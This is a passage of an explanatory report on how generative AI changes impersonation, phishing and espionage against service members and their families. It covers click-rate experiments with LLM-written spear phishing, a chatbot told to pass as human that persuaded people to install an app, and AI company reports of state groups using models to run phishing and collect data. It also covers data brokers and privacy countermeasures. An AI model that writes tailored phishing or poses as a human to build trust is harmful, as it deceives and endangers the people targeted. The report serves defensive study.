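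The American and Ukrainian warnings about military families describe no comparable intelligence case, though one may have gone undetected or unpublished. In a 2024 advisory, the FBI described hackers working for the IRGC who impersonated their targets' family members, but the use of synthetic media in that case is labelled "not reported". The impostors who used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials also targeted relatives, but they may have been fraudsters rather than intelligence operatives.

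Russian services may have had little need for voice clones in the prisoner cases, because a captor can put the prisoner himself on the phone. A clone of a deployed sailor's voice would be more useful against his wife, who expects calls from unfamiliar numbers at unusual hours and would gladly tell him what other families had heard about the ship's return. Criminals already have the means to make such a call. Units should therefore prepare families for it, for instance with a code word (covered under checking identity), but should describe voice cloning as a criminal method that spies could adopt.

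AI can also invent a relative. In a video that spread on TikTok, a tearful woman said that her husband had gone missing along with half his brigade and that Ukraine's commanders were hiding it. Detector Media's *The fake video about the "disappearance of half a brigade"* reports that analysts at VoxCheck, a fact-checking project, concluded partly from her facial expressions and movements that AI had generated her. This case is "synthetic media confirmed". The people the video frightened most probably included real wives of soldiers in that brigade.

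### How common ordinary fraud is

Most impostors who contact a military family are probably after money. In 2025 "military consumers", a group that includes veterans and families, reported 53,466 imposter scams to the US Federal Trade Commission. They lost more than $249 million, with a median loss of $1,100, according to *What to Know About Scams Targeting Military Consumers* (2026) from Wisconsin's consumer protection agency, DATCP. Military Times put the 2024 losses at $178 million, so losses rose about 40% in a year. AI may have contributed, but these totals do not separate scams that used it from the rest.

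Imposter scams made up 46% of military consumers' fraud reports, compared with nearly one in three among all consumers, according to the FTC. The Military Wallet's *Military Scams*, from a commercial site, breaks down the commission's 2025 figures for fraud of every kind:

| Group | Fraud reports | Share with a loss | Total loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans and retirees | 92,027 | 29% | $522 million | $700 |
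| Active-duty members | 9,753 | 34% | $64 million | $699 |
| Their spouses and children | 8,547 | 40% | $49 million | $433 |
| Reserve and National Guard | 6,951 | 31% | $49 million | $600 |

Veterans and retirees filed nearly four in five of the reports, so the totals are a poor guide to the families of serving troops. Spouses and children lost money most often, though usually less of it. The Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, found the same among spouses who reported scams to it (BBB, 2026). Spouses may be less likely than soldiers to report a failed scam, so this does not prove they are easier to fool. Their reported losses fell from the $54 million that MOAA's *Military-Connected Consumers Lost Over $580 Million to Fraud Last Year* gives for 2024, while the total for all four groups rose.

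American consumers as a whole reported 34,519 impostors posing as a friend or relative in 2025, compared with 485,353 posing as businesses. A spouse who gets a suspicious message is therefore much more likely to be dealing with someone posing as a business, such as a bank, than as a friend or relative. The figures cannot be used to estimate how often spies approach families, because someone who tells a friendly stranger when a ship is due home loses no money and has no reason to complain to a consumer agency.

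### What families lack

Official devices, training and a chain of command give service members some protection, but their relatives usually have none of these. In May 2026 Central Command gained the ability to turn off location sharing on the smartphones it manages, but it cannot do this on a spouse's own phone, which may hold the same photographs and travel plans.

A commander can order sailors to attend a briefing but can only invite their spouses. Parents may live far from the base, and an unmarried partner may not appear in any military record. Notices like the Navy's go to commands, so these people hear of them only if the sailor passes them on or the press reports them. Before a deployment, the unit could ask each sailor which relatives or partners should get its warnings, and send the warnings to them directly.

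Relatives also need a way to report suspicious messages. In April the Navy told its personnel to report them to their unit's IT department, which was little help to relatives in other states. The August notice was more useful to families because it included a website and a phone app through which anyone can send tips to the Navy's investigators, anonymously if they wish. Some families will still hesitate to report. Streyder called the threats "silencing", and the people who had described them to her feared retaliation if they spoke to reporters.

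Families need to receive information as well as provide it. Researchers had linked CyberCaliphate to Russia before the Associated Press contacted the five wives, but nobody had told the women. Many of them still believed that Islamic State sympathisers had threatened their children.

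## Estimating what generative AI changes in cost and scale

Foreign intelligence services do not publish how many service members and relatives they approach, so outsiders cannot measure how much AI has added to the number. Researchers have instead measured single steps in an approach, such as how many people click a link in a tailored email and, in one study, how much people come to trust a stranger who writes to them every day. AI companies have also described state-backed users they caught. This evidence supports a rough estimate of what has become cheaper, but it is much weaker on how many more secrets get out.

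### A field experiment with 7,700 university staff

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its security training. For 4,010 of them, a web search on the email address turned up some public information. Language models summarised this information, chose a plausible sender and wrote a personalised email. The researchers sent such emails to 3,310 people. For another 100, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote the emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got a generic message, either a fake password notice or an AI-written survey invitation.

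The main result is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a phishing message. It does not measure recruitment or secrets lost. In this experiment it did not even measure stolen passwords, because the link led to a page of security advice.

| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
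| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's headline figures mix the last two columns. The 10.0% for AI is a share of emails sent, but the 24.2% for hand-written emails and the roughly 4% for generic ones are shares of emails delivered. This barely affects the comparison between AI and the human writer, because nearly all emails from both were delivered.

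A bigger problem with the claim that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate is that most people who got a generic message had no public information online, and they may use their work email differently from people who do. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 messages that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click. Compared with this group, AI personalisation raised the click rate about 1.8 times, which is still a substantial effect.

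The figure for hand-written emails comes from one writer's emails to 99 recipients. With so few recipients, that writer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%. Even the low end is well above the AI's result, but a less skilled writer might not have matched it.

Other features of the experiment affected the click rate in both directions. The university had warned staff that phishing emails were coming, which probably reduced clicks. The models were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, so an attacker with better ones might get more clicks. On the other hand, the researchers exempted their emails from the spam filter, though this may not matter much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it. Academics also expect invitations from strangers, unlike a machinist's mate. More public information did not simply mean more clicks, as the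 next section explains.

### The cost of writing to 10,000 people

Generating 4,010 AI emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor. Including web searches, the total cost was about $120, or $0.03 per email. The 100 hand-written emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes.

Suppose that a hostile service wants to write to 10,000 people, and that it pays its writers $20 an hour. That wage is an assumption. If the click rates from Braunschweig held, the two methods would compare as follows:

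| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 125 hours of computing | About 1,200 hours of work |
| Cost | $300 | $24,000 |
| Clicks | About 1,000 | About 2,420 |
| Cost per click | $0.30 | About $10 |

Human writers get more than twice as many clicks as AI, but each one costs about 33 times as much. For $24,000, AI could write 800,000 emails, nearly one for every soldier and civilian employee who received Lt. Gen. Hale's memo. AI therefore favours broad targeting, because an intelligence service that does not know which of 10,000 sailors has money troubles or a useful job can write to all of them and see who responds.

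The comparison looks different when the targets are few and valuable. Suppose that five people in a headquarters can open a file the service wants. AI emails to all five cost 15 cents and give a 41% chance that at least one person clicks. Hand-written emails cost about $12, take 35 minutes and give a 75% chance. (Both figures assume that the five decide independently. Colleagues who share an office may warn each other.)

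Writing by hand costs about $2.37 more per email and adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of a click, so it is worth doing when a click is worth more than about $17. An intelligence service would presumably pay far more than that to get into the account of an admiral's aide. Cost alone would rarely lead it to use AI against a target it has already chosen, although a shortage of good writers might.

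### A smaller test of AI against experts

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different type of email. Fully automated AI emails and emails written by human experts both had a click rate of 54%. The rate was 56% when a person checked and corrected the AI's work, and 12% for a control message adapted from ordinary spam.

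Each group had only about 25 members, so the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The emails also differed in content. The AI emails referred to each recipient's own work, while the expert emails offered everyone a place on the same broad research project. A formatting error changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and these had a click rate of 72%, which implies about 38% for the other 13. Whether the experts did better or worse than the AI depends on how one treats the error.

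The click rates were also higher than in Braunschweig, about five times as high for the AI emails and twice as high for the hand-written ones. The choice of participants probably explains part of the difference. They had volunteered through flyers and mailing lists at universities, had told the researchers their field, and expected "targeted marketing emails". A soldier has not volunteered to receive such emails and has less reason to open a message from a stranger.

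The study's cost figures are useful for testing the example above:

- Its authors needed about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, nearly five times as long as the writer in the German experiment. At that pace, 10,000 emails would take 5,600 hours and cost $112,000.
- They put the cost of developing their AI system at $16,120. If the service in the example had to pay this first, AI would be cheaper than the seven-minute writer only for campaigns of more than about 6,800 people. Later campaigns would not have to pay it again.
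- They used a global average wage of $2.25 an hour for attackers abroad. At that wage, the human writers in the example would cost $2,700, and each of their clicks would cost a little under four times as much as one from AI, instead of 33 times.

AI saves a lot of money compared with well-paid writers, but only a modest amount compared with badly paid ones. Many intelligence services may do best with a mixed method, in which a person checks and corrects an AI draft. This took less than three minutes per email on average, which costs under a dollar at $20 an hour.

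Cheap messages are not always convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working Americans judged AI-written emails that used up to four levels of detail about their jobs. Each added level raised by 28% the odds that participants said they would click, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were simulated, so their answers may not match what they would do at work. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated about 18,000 emails from public social media posts. These emails scored as more believable than real phishing emails, but the researchers sent none to the people whose posts they used, so the study has no click rate.

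### A week of conversation with a chatbot

Recruiters and honey traps depend more on long conversations than on a single email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could build trust over seven days. The team told participants that they would be writing to two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day each. One was a chatbot instructed to pass for human. It waited before replying, made small typing errors and stayed offline at night.

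On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human partner. Participants also reported trusting the chatbot more and sent it most of their messages.

Only 22 people finished the experiment, so these percentages amount to about ten people against four. Another ten dropped out. Most participants came from one university's community and its networks, and the researchers asked them to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying on the first day. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work. An experienced handler would probably have been more persuasive. The two partners also recommended different apps with different cover stories.

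The request was small. Installing a puzzle app for someone in a university study is very different from photographing a pier. It is closer to what Hamas wanted from Israeli soldiers, who only had to install an app for sharing pictures.

The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that a chatbot can keep up a friendly correspondence for a week without being exposed as AI. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, a simple excuse was enough. Some participants suspected AI and asked, but nearly all of them accepted the denial. A correspondent's patience and attention are therefore not good evidence that the correspondent is human, even when a soldier seems too junior to be worth that much of a person's time.

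The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. From late 2024 they asked specifically about AI, and all 34 people interviewed after that said they had used it daily. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Nobody reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than AI access. Managers also kept the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, for their most skilled staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

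Criminal scammers may have different costs from an intelligence service, but both must decide which parts of a long deception to automate. The scammers have a strong financial reason to choose well.

### What AI companies have caught state-backed users doing

Companies that run AI models can see what their users ask for, and some publish reports on the hostile users they have banned. What these companies report has changed within about a year. In October 2025 Michael Flossman, who leads threat intelligence engineering at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the company had seen only "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*. In February 2026 Google had still seen no breakthrough by state-backed groups, according to its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). By September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*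 (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described operations in which AI did most of the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

In the cases Google describes, attackers mostly used AI to prepare. An Iranian group gave Google's model a target's biography and had the model devise a persona or scenario that the target might respond to. A North Korean group known for posing as corporate recruiters looked up defence and cybersecurity companies, particular technical jobs and their salaries. A fake recruiter with this information can offer the right job at a believable salary, so applicants can no longer rely on clumsy details to identify a fake offer. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which AI helps an attacker keep up a conversation over several messages before sending anything harmful.

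OpenAI has reported similar cases. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described fake applicants for remote IT jobs whose behaviour matched known North Korean schemes. This reverses the usual approach, since the impostor is the applicant and a defence contractor could be the target. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described an influence campaign whose operators invented personas of people living in the United States and of Chinese immigrants. They also asked for code to automate their logins and manage accounts on several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that hostile users typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that some switch between AI models.

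In the most relevant case Anthropic reports, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, including defence and intelligence bodies, embassies and drone makers. Its AI system registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and watched for victims, while the human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and copied their conversations. The stolen accounts could be used for impersonation in the way the FBI and German agencies have described, but Anthropic does not report that the group did this.

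In another case, a Chinese-speaking group ran 13 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on a schedule to collect public material, including US military and government websites and social media personas. Other software summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates, so this kind of collection evidently does not require long experience.

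| User | Use of AI | Who reported it | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state-backed group | Research on targets, personas, translation | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Confirmed for the personas |
| North Korean state-backed group | Research on companies, jobs and salaries | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Not reported |
| Influence campaign with invented personas | Social media posts, code for managing accounts | OpenAI | Confirmed for the posts |
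| Russian espionage group | Running phishing and sorting stolen data | Anthropic | Not reported |
| Chinese-speaking group | Collecting and summarising public military material | Anthropic | Not reported |

The label "confirmed" here is based on a company's examination of its own records, which outsiders cannot check. In the cases labelled "not reported", the company confirmed that the group used AI but did not say that AI generated the messages or pictures victims saw.

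These reports are incomplete. A company sees only the misuse of its own models, and careful attackers may choose other providers or run a model themselves, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It adds that 67.3% of 832 accounts Anthropic studied used AI to write malicious software, while the use of AI for phishing fell. Attackers may care less about better-written messages, or they may now write them with models no company monitors. Companies also see their users' requests more clearly than the effect on victims. None of the state cases above shows AI recruiting a service member or running a honey trap.

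### From cheap messages to lost secrets

The argument that AI greatly increases the intelligence threat has several steps. AI makes tailored messages cheap, so hostile services send more of them. More messages bring more clicks and replies, which lead to more stolen accounts and more recruits, and eventually to more lost secrets. The experiments support the first step well, but the later steps are less certain.

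The price of messages probably wasn't holding states back. Korbein Schultz's handler paid him about $42,000, enough to send human-written emails to 17,500 people at $2.40 each. An intelligence service that spends this much on one sergeant can afford human writers. It can also reach many people without AI, as the fake job advertisement that drew more than 400 CVs showed.

Besides paying writers, a service has to find ones who know the language and the slang, and it has to trust them. The Hamas operators had to make excuses for their poor Hebrew, which a language model could have corrected. The Iranian group in Google's account used AI to translate and to understand unfamiliar phrases. The gain from AI is probably greatest for small services and for proxies who lack fluent speakers. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used AI to build a system that compiles dossiers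 from mobile phone data, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

Sending more messages also gives more people a chance to report them. If one recipient in 100 reported a suspicious email (an invented rate), a campaign against 10,000 people would produce 100 reports, while one against five people would probably produce none. Czybik and colleagues point out that a filter could have caught their emails because they reused sender names. Attackers can vary the names, but a broad campaign still tends to leave some pattern. A unit will see the pattern only if somebody collects and compares the reports.

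Defenders can use cheap AI as well. In the tests by Heiding and colleagues, one commercial model flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails, and screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9. It flagged none of the 18 genuine emails, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms would be rare in a busy headquarters. Such a filter can protect a spouse's private phone only if someone installs it there.

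#### Clicks are not recruits

How much a click matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a password or access to a device is close to success once the target clicks, but a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or hardware key, does not work on a false site. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click makes money for a criminal. They used rates from online marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%, and left espionage out of their cost model because its gains are not financial. Those rates would give between 6 and 79 successes from the 1,000 AI clicks in the example, but nobody knows whether they fit account theft, let alone spying.

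A click on a message is almost no indication that the target can be recruited. Jinchao Wei recognised the approach as espionage within days and carried on for the money. Better writing would not have made him more willing, or given a sailor without his access anything to sell. AI can help a recruiter find more people like Wei but cannot create them, so its effect on account theft should be larger than its effect on recruitment.

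#### Handlers and analysts

A recruit needs a handler who can judge what he knows, pay him, calm him down and notice if he has started working with the police. Suppose an intelligence service has enough handlers for 20 recruits. If AI raises the number of promising replies from 100 to 1,000, the service can still handle only 20, but it can pick the best 20 from a larger group. At first, AI may therefore bring the service better-placed recruits rather than more of them.

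AI can take over part of the handler's work. In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the opening and trust-building work, which consists mostly of scripted text. If AI did all of that work, about 40 people could in principle do what 300 do now. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that some compounds have already tried letting one worker use AI to run several conversations at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency targeting young men in Indonesia that went further, combining manual work with an automated chatbot. That case was a scam, and the chatbot's text counts as "synthetic media confirmed".

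An intelligence service would probably save less than the scammers. A good recruit may need attention for years after he agrees, whereas a scam ends when the victim runs out of money. Some of the work happens offline. The killers in Ukraine needed somebody to post a bottle or come to a flat, and Schultz's handler wanted to meet him at a motor race. A service may also hesitate to let a chatbot ask for secrets, since one careless sentence could expose the operation. The scam managers kept people in charge of the last stage, which suggests that this worry is realistic, though it may fade as the models improve.

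The shortage of analysts seems to limit spying less than it did. Someone has to read the stolen mail, sort the CVs and work out which of a thousand trivial facts about a ship matter, and AI is already doing this kind of work. Axios reports that a single Chinese office gathering intelligence on religious affairs, which used to need many teams of analysts, now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The Russian group in Anthropic's account used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

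These figures measure output, and no outside party has checked how accurate the investigations are. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. He was describing surveillance by authoritarian states, mostly of people they already watch. The effect could be different for foreign targets, because a service with spare analysts has time to look at a junior sailor's posts or a family support group that it would once have ignored.

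#### Newer models

The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in their study a year earlier. In a small trial by Czybik and colleagues, a stronger commercial model produced better profiles than the models in their main experiment. The gap between 10% and 24% has therefore probably narrowed, and at three cents an email, writing by hand would be pointless for most targets even if some gap remained.

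Better prose has limited effect because many people will not click on anything from a stranger. Models that can run an operation for days with little supervision, as in Anthropic's Russian case, may bring a greater change. They reduce the need for skilled operators as well as writers. This weakens the objection that states could always afford the labour, since skilled operators are hard to hire at any price.

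Units can reasonably plan now for more numerous and better-tailored attempts to steal accounts, and for more first contacts that look professional. There is less reason to expect a matching rise in recruited spies, although this could change if intelligence services come to trust AI with long conversations. They would then no longer have to reserve them for people with obvious access, and would hold more of them with recruits in training, junior sailors, spouses and parents. A security officer might notice this before any AI company reports it, if several such people describe long, friendly exchanges with strangers who have not yet asked for anything.

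## Reducing the personal information an impersonator can use

AI can write an email tailored to a service member or relative for three cents, but it needs personal facts about the recipient. Exposed information means any such facts that a stranger can find or buy. A household can take down its own posts in an evening, but it has less influence over what friends and the unit's press office publish, and very little over companies that trade in personal data.

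### Searching, removing and repeating

The Department of the Navy's April 2026 notice lists 15 recommendations, lettered a to o, which can serve as a checklist. Seven mostly protect information, and the other eight mostly protect accounts and devices.

| Item | What the Navy recommends | Mostly protects |
|---|---|---|
| a | Remove personal details that appear in a web search | Information |
| b | Set social media privacy to the highest level and re-check it | Information |
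| c | Pause posts, or check what their backgrounds reveal | Information |
| d | Ask contacts to limit posts about you or to get your approval first | Information |
| e | Research strangers who try to connect | Information |
| h | Turn off apps' access to location, camera, microphone and texts if they don't need it | Information |
| l | Check who owns a dating app and how it protects data before using it | Information |
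| f, g | Use strong, separate passwords or passkeys, and multi-factor authentication | Accounts |
| i, j | Update and lock devices; turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth when not in use | Devices |
| k, n, o | Check downloads, pop-ups and messages before clicking | Accounts and devices |
| m | Avoid public Wi-Fi and use a reputable virtual private network | Accounts and devices |

A sailor who followed only the account and device steps would be harder to hack but just as easy to find. The information steps work best in this order:

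1. Search. Start with what a stranger would have, such as a name and a home town, and stay logged out of social media, because a logged-in user sees posts that strangers cannot. Search for every member of the household, and for their phone numbers and email addresses. In August the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told personnel to review relatives' accounts as well as their own, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy secretary warns of ‘coordinated, multi-domain’ campaign against personnel and installations*.
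2. Remove or restrict. Ask the website to delete the page as well as asking the search engine to drop the result, since the page otherwise stays online. Begin with pages that connect two facts, such as a sailor's name and his children's school. Then restrict old posts and friend lists, and remove anything that shows a tie to the Navy or a daily routine.
3. Ask friends and relatives to limit their posts. A specific request works better than a general plea for caution. A grandmother can easily leave out the ship's name and the date of the homecoming.
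4. Repeat. The Navy warns that app updates can change privacy settings, but it does not say how often to check. Every three months is reasonable, with an extra check before a deployment and after a move or a mention in the news.

With the family's consent, a security officer can test the clean-up by asking a colleague who does not know them to search for 30 minutes, starting with the sailor's name, both before and after it. If the colleague found the home address in ten minutes the first time and cannot find it the second time, the clean-up has helped.

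### What false profiles learned from soldiers on exercise

In the summer of 2018, researchers from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited body in Riga, acted as the enemy during a military exercise in an allied country. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes three to four weeks of preparation. The team created Facebook pages and closed groups as bait, posed as real and invented people, befriended soldiers, and used people-search engines.

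The researchers identified every member of certain units, pinpointed several battalions and learned of troop movements. They located some participants to within about a kilometre, including soldiers from units essential to the mission. They also got phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment from all the participants they targeted with social engineering. At least two soldiers left their posts to meet a woman whose profile the researchers had made up on the dating app Tinder, according to VOA.

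The soldiers whom the team contacted revealed more than their social media accounts showed. A private profile therefore gives little protection if its owner chats with a stranger, so item e is as important as the privacy settings. The settings were also unreliable. One Facebook feature listed people as employees of the armed forces even when they had hidden their workplace. The researchers reported the fault, but it is still a reason to delete an employer's name instead of hiding it.

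Within two hours, Facebook removed pages that copied the official armed forces page, while the other bait pages survived for two weeks. Of four profiles in the names of real military people, two lasted two hours, one a day, and one stayed up. Facebook did not suspend the invented person's profile or the closed groups. The armed forces had reported several of the fakes, so alert soldiers limited the team's reach.

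Bay and Biteniece do not say how many soldiers the team approached or how many ignored it, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. They also do not report any use of synthetic media. The team ran the experiment years before chatbots could keep up this kind of conversation.

### What the armed forces publish themselves

Some exposed information comes from the military. For GAO's 2025 review, its investigators searched for sensitive information and found a press release that named and pictured a service member who had completed urban sniper training. Using a detail in the release, they found the person's date of birth and photographs of relatives. They also found sellers on ordinary websites and the dark web offering what were supposedly service members' names, personal emails and phone numbers.

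Even if the sniper's family had locked every account, the press release would still have been public. Defence Department guidance allows public affairs staff to withhold information that would threaten a service member's safety or privacy, so a commander can ask them to leave surnames and home towns out of captions, at least for people in sensitive jobs.

In another of GAO's hypothetical scenarios, a senior official is at a conference. His spouse posts a photograph from the hotel lobby with other military speakers in the background, and a game he downloaded for their child can read his contacts, messages and location. Families do these things routinely, so a household check should cover the children's apps too.

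GAO found that 24 of 36 training documents discussed the risks of public digital information, but 19 of those 24 dealt with operations security, and none covered insider threats. Only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command showed that they had done all four kinds of security assessment the department requires. The Navy and Space Force had completed none, citing limited resources. Officials told GAO that the department had left the problem to units, such as a commanding officer preparing a ship for departure. In May 2026 GAO still listed all 12 of its recommendations as open. A commander therefore cannot assume that a higher headquarters has already checked what the public can see.

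### What data brokers sell

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal information. Their sources include public records, mobile apps and other companies' customer lists, so a family that posts nothing online can still appear in their files.

For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University tested how easily a stranger could buy such data. They searched 533 brokers' websites for words such as "military", contacted 12 brokers and bought from three. They first used a US web address, then returned to the same three brokers with an address ending in .asia and an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore.

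| Buyer's address | People in the list | Price each | Details beyond contact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 5,000 active-duty members | $0.20 | Branch or agency |
| US | 5,000 friends and relatives | $0.20 | None listed |
| US | 15,000 military personnel | About $0.22 | Health conditions |
| US | 5,000 active-duty members | $0.125 | None listed |
| US | 4,951 active-duty members in and around Washington | $0.213 | Income, credit rating, politics, religion |
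| .asia | 5,000 members and veterans in and around Washington | $0.32 | None listed |
| .asia | 5,000 members and veterans | $0.12 | Home value, interest in gambling |
| .asia | 5,048 members and veterans, some near named bases | $0.25 | Net worth, credit rating, children's ages and sexes |

The eight lists held about 50,000 records, though some may be on the same people. They cost roughly $10,400, about a quarter of what Sergeant Korbein Schultz's handler paid him. The data on credit ratings and gambling interests would help a recruiter find people with money worries, and the list of friends and relatives would help someone approach families.

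Contact details for 10,000 people would cost $2,000 at $0.20 each, nearly seven times the $300 cost of using AI to write to them in the earlier example. Buying data could therefore become the larger expense in a broad campaign. Still, $2,000 is a small expense for a state, and other brokers advertised much larger military lists for as little as one cent per person.

The brokers' checks varied. One said it would verify the team's identity unless the team paid by wire, then accepted a wire payment and sent the data without asking who the buyers were. Two others refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a verified company. A location broker said it would not sell data around military sites.

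The payments came through Duke and carried its name, which may have reassured any broker who looked. But the researchers had ruled out using deception, while a spy could invent a respectable-looking company with a website. The study shows that a buyer who seemed to be in Asia could get the data, but not that an intelligence service has bought it.

### How the law has changed

Few federal rules restricted these sales in 2023. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act took effect on 24 June 2024, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It bars brokers from supplying sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. The data covered include military status and information about anyone under 17, according to an FTC letter. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

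In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers, reminding them of the law and saying that some had offered products involving people's military status. The letters imposed no penalties.

A Justice Department rule issued in January 2025 also restricts bulk transfers of sensitive data to certain countries. Pentagon officials told GAO that the rule does not stop sales inside the United States or to foreign buyers with no connection to those countries. A cover company in Singapore could hide who controls it, and the broker might not check closely. The 2024 law defines a broker as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people the data describes, so an app that sells its own users' data may not be covered.

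A Senate bill from April 2025 would ban the sale of lists of service members to hostile states and require sales contracts to forbid buyers from passing the lists on to those states. The bill had made no progress by May 2026, according to the unofficial site congress.wiki (*Protecting Military Servicemembers’ Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2025*, 2025). Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) argues that the U.S. government has little incentive to regulate data brokers because it exploits the same data.

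Some states go further. California now has a single platform for sending deletion requests to data brokers, but the requests reach only brokers that have registered. The state's privacy regulator began 2026 by settling with two companies over alleged failures to register, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). Maryland has one of the country's strictest privacy laws, but advocates allege that brokers break it by selling data to police and immigration agencies, according to Joffe-Block's *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (2026).

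### Does less information mean less risk?

The phishing experiment at TU Braunschweig seems to contradict the advice to reduce exposed information. Czybik and colleagues, from TU Berlin and other institutions, divided the recipients of AI-personalised emails into three groups by the length of the profile AI had compiled on each person. The people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. The researchers also sent two kinds of generic email to some people in each group, which the table combines.

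| Public information | Clicks on AI-personalised emails | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |
| Low | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| High | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

The researchers attribute this to the AI's poor use of long inputs. They say it repeated the facts in a short, specific email when it had only a few, but paraphrased, dropped details and drifted off the subject when it had many. Their measurements support this only in part. The wording of the profiles moved further from the source material as the amount of information grew, but the share of profile words that appeared in the email was almost the same in every group, at 17% or 18%.

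The generic emails offer some further support, because people with long profiles clicked on them as often as the low group did. If they were simply more careful, they should have clicked less. Personalisation more than doubled the click rate in the low group but barely raised it in the high group. However, ten clicks out of 183 are consistent with a true rate of 3% to 10%, so a difference in caution could have gone unnoticed. Well-known academics may also be used to flattering invitations and ignore them.

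Even if the explanation is right, it describes a weakness of small 2025 models that read only the first five search results. A better model could pick out the two facts that matter. Heiding and colleagues tested an AI system that produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases.

Profiles in the "low" group could also run to roughly 350 words, so the experiment compares people who were all exposed to some extent. The researchers could not personalise emails for the 48% of staff about whom they found nothing. Clicks also measure only one use of personal information. Someone who wants to threaten a family needs its address, and a longer profile is more likely to contain it.

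Breaking the link between a person and an email address should help most, since the attack began with a search for the address. A sailor could use one address publicly and another, which appears nowhere online, for family and banking. Halving a long public biography may achieve little, because a few facts are enough for a convincing email. Czybik and colleagues still recommend limiting unnecessary personal details, and their institute, BIFOLD, repeated the advice in *AI Goes Phishing*.

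### What the precautions cost

Families rely on social media during deployments, and a spouse who leaves every support group may lose practical help as well as company. The Navy recognises this by asking people to pause posts only if they can. Posting later is often a good compromise, because a homecoming photograph posted the next day does not reveal the ship's arrival in advance.

Administrators can keep support groups open to relatives but closed to strangers by confirming each new member with the unit and removing accounts that nobody recognizes. Members should still leave ship names and dates out of their posts, because NATO's researchers used closed groups to collect information.

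Veterans looking for work need employers to find them. They can publish their skills but share their clearance, former unit and equipment only with employers they have checked. Deleting every account also leaves friends with no genuine profile to compare with an impostor's request.

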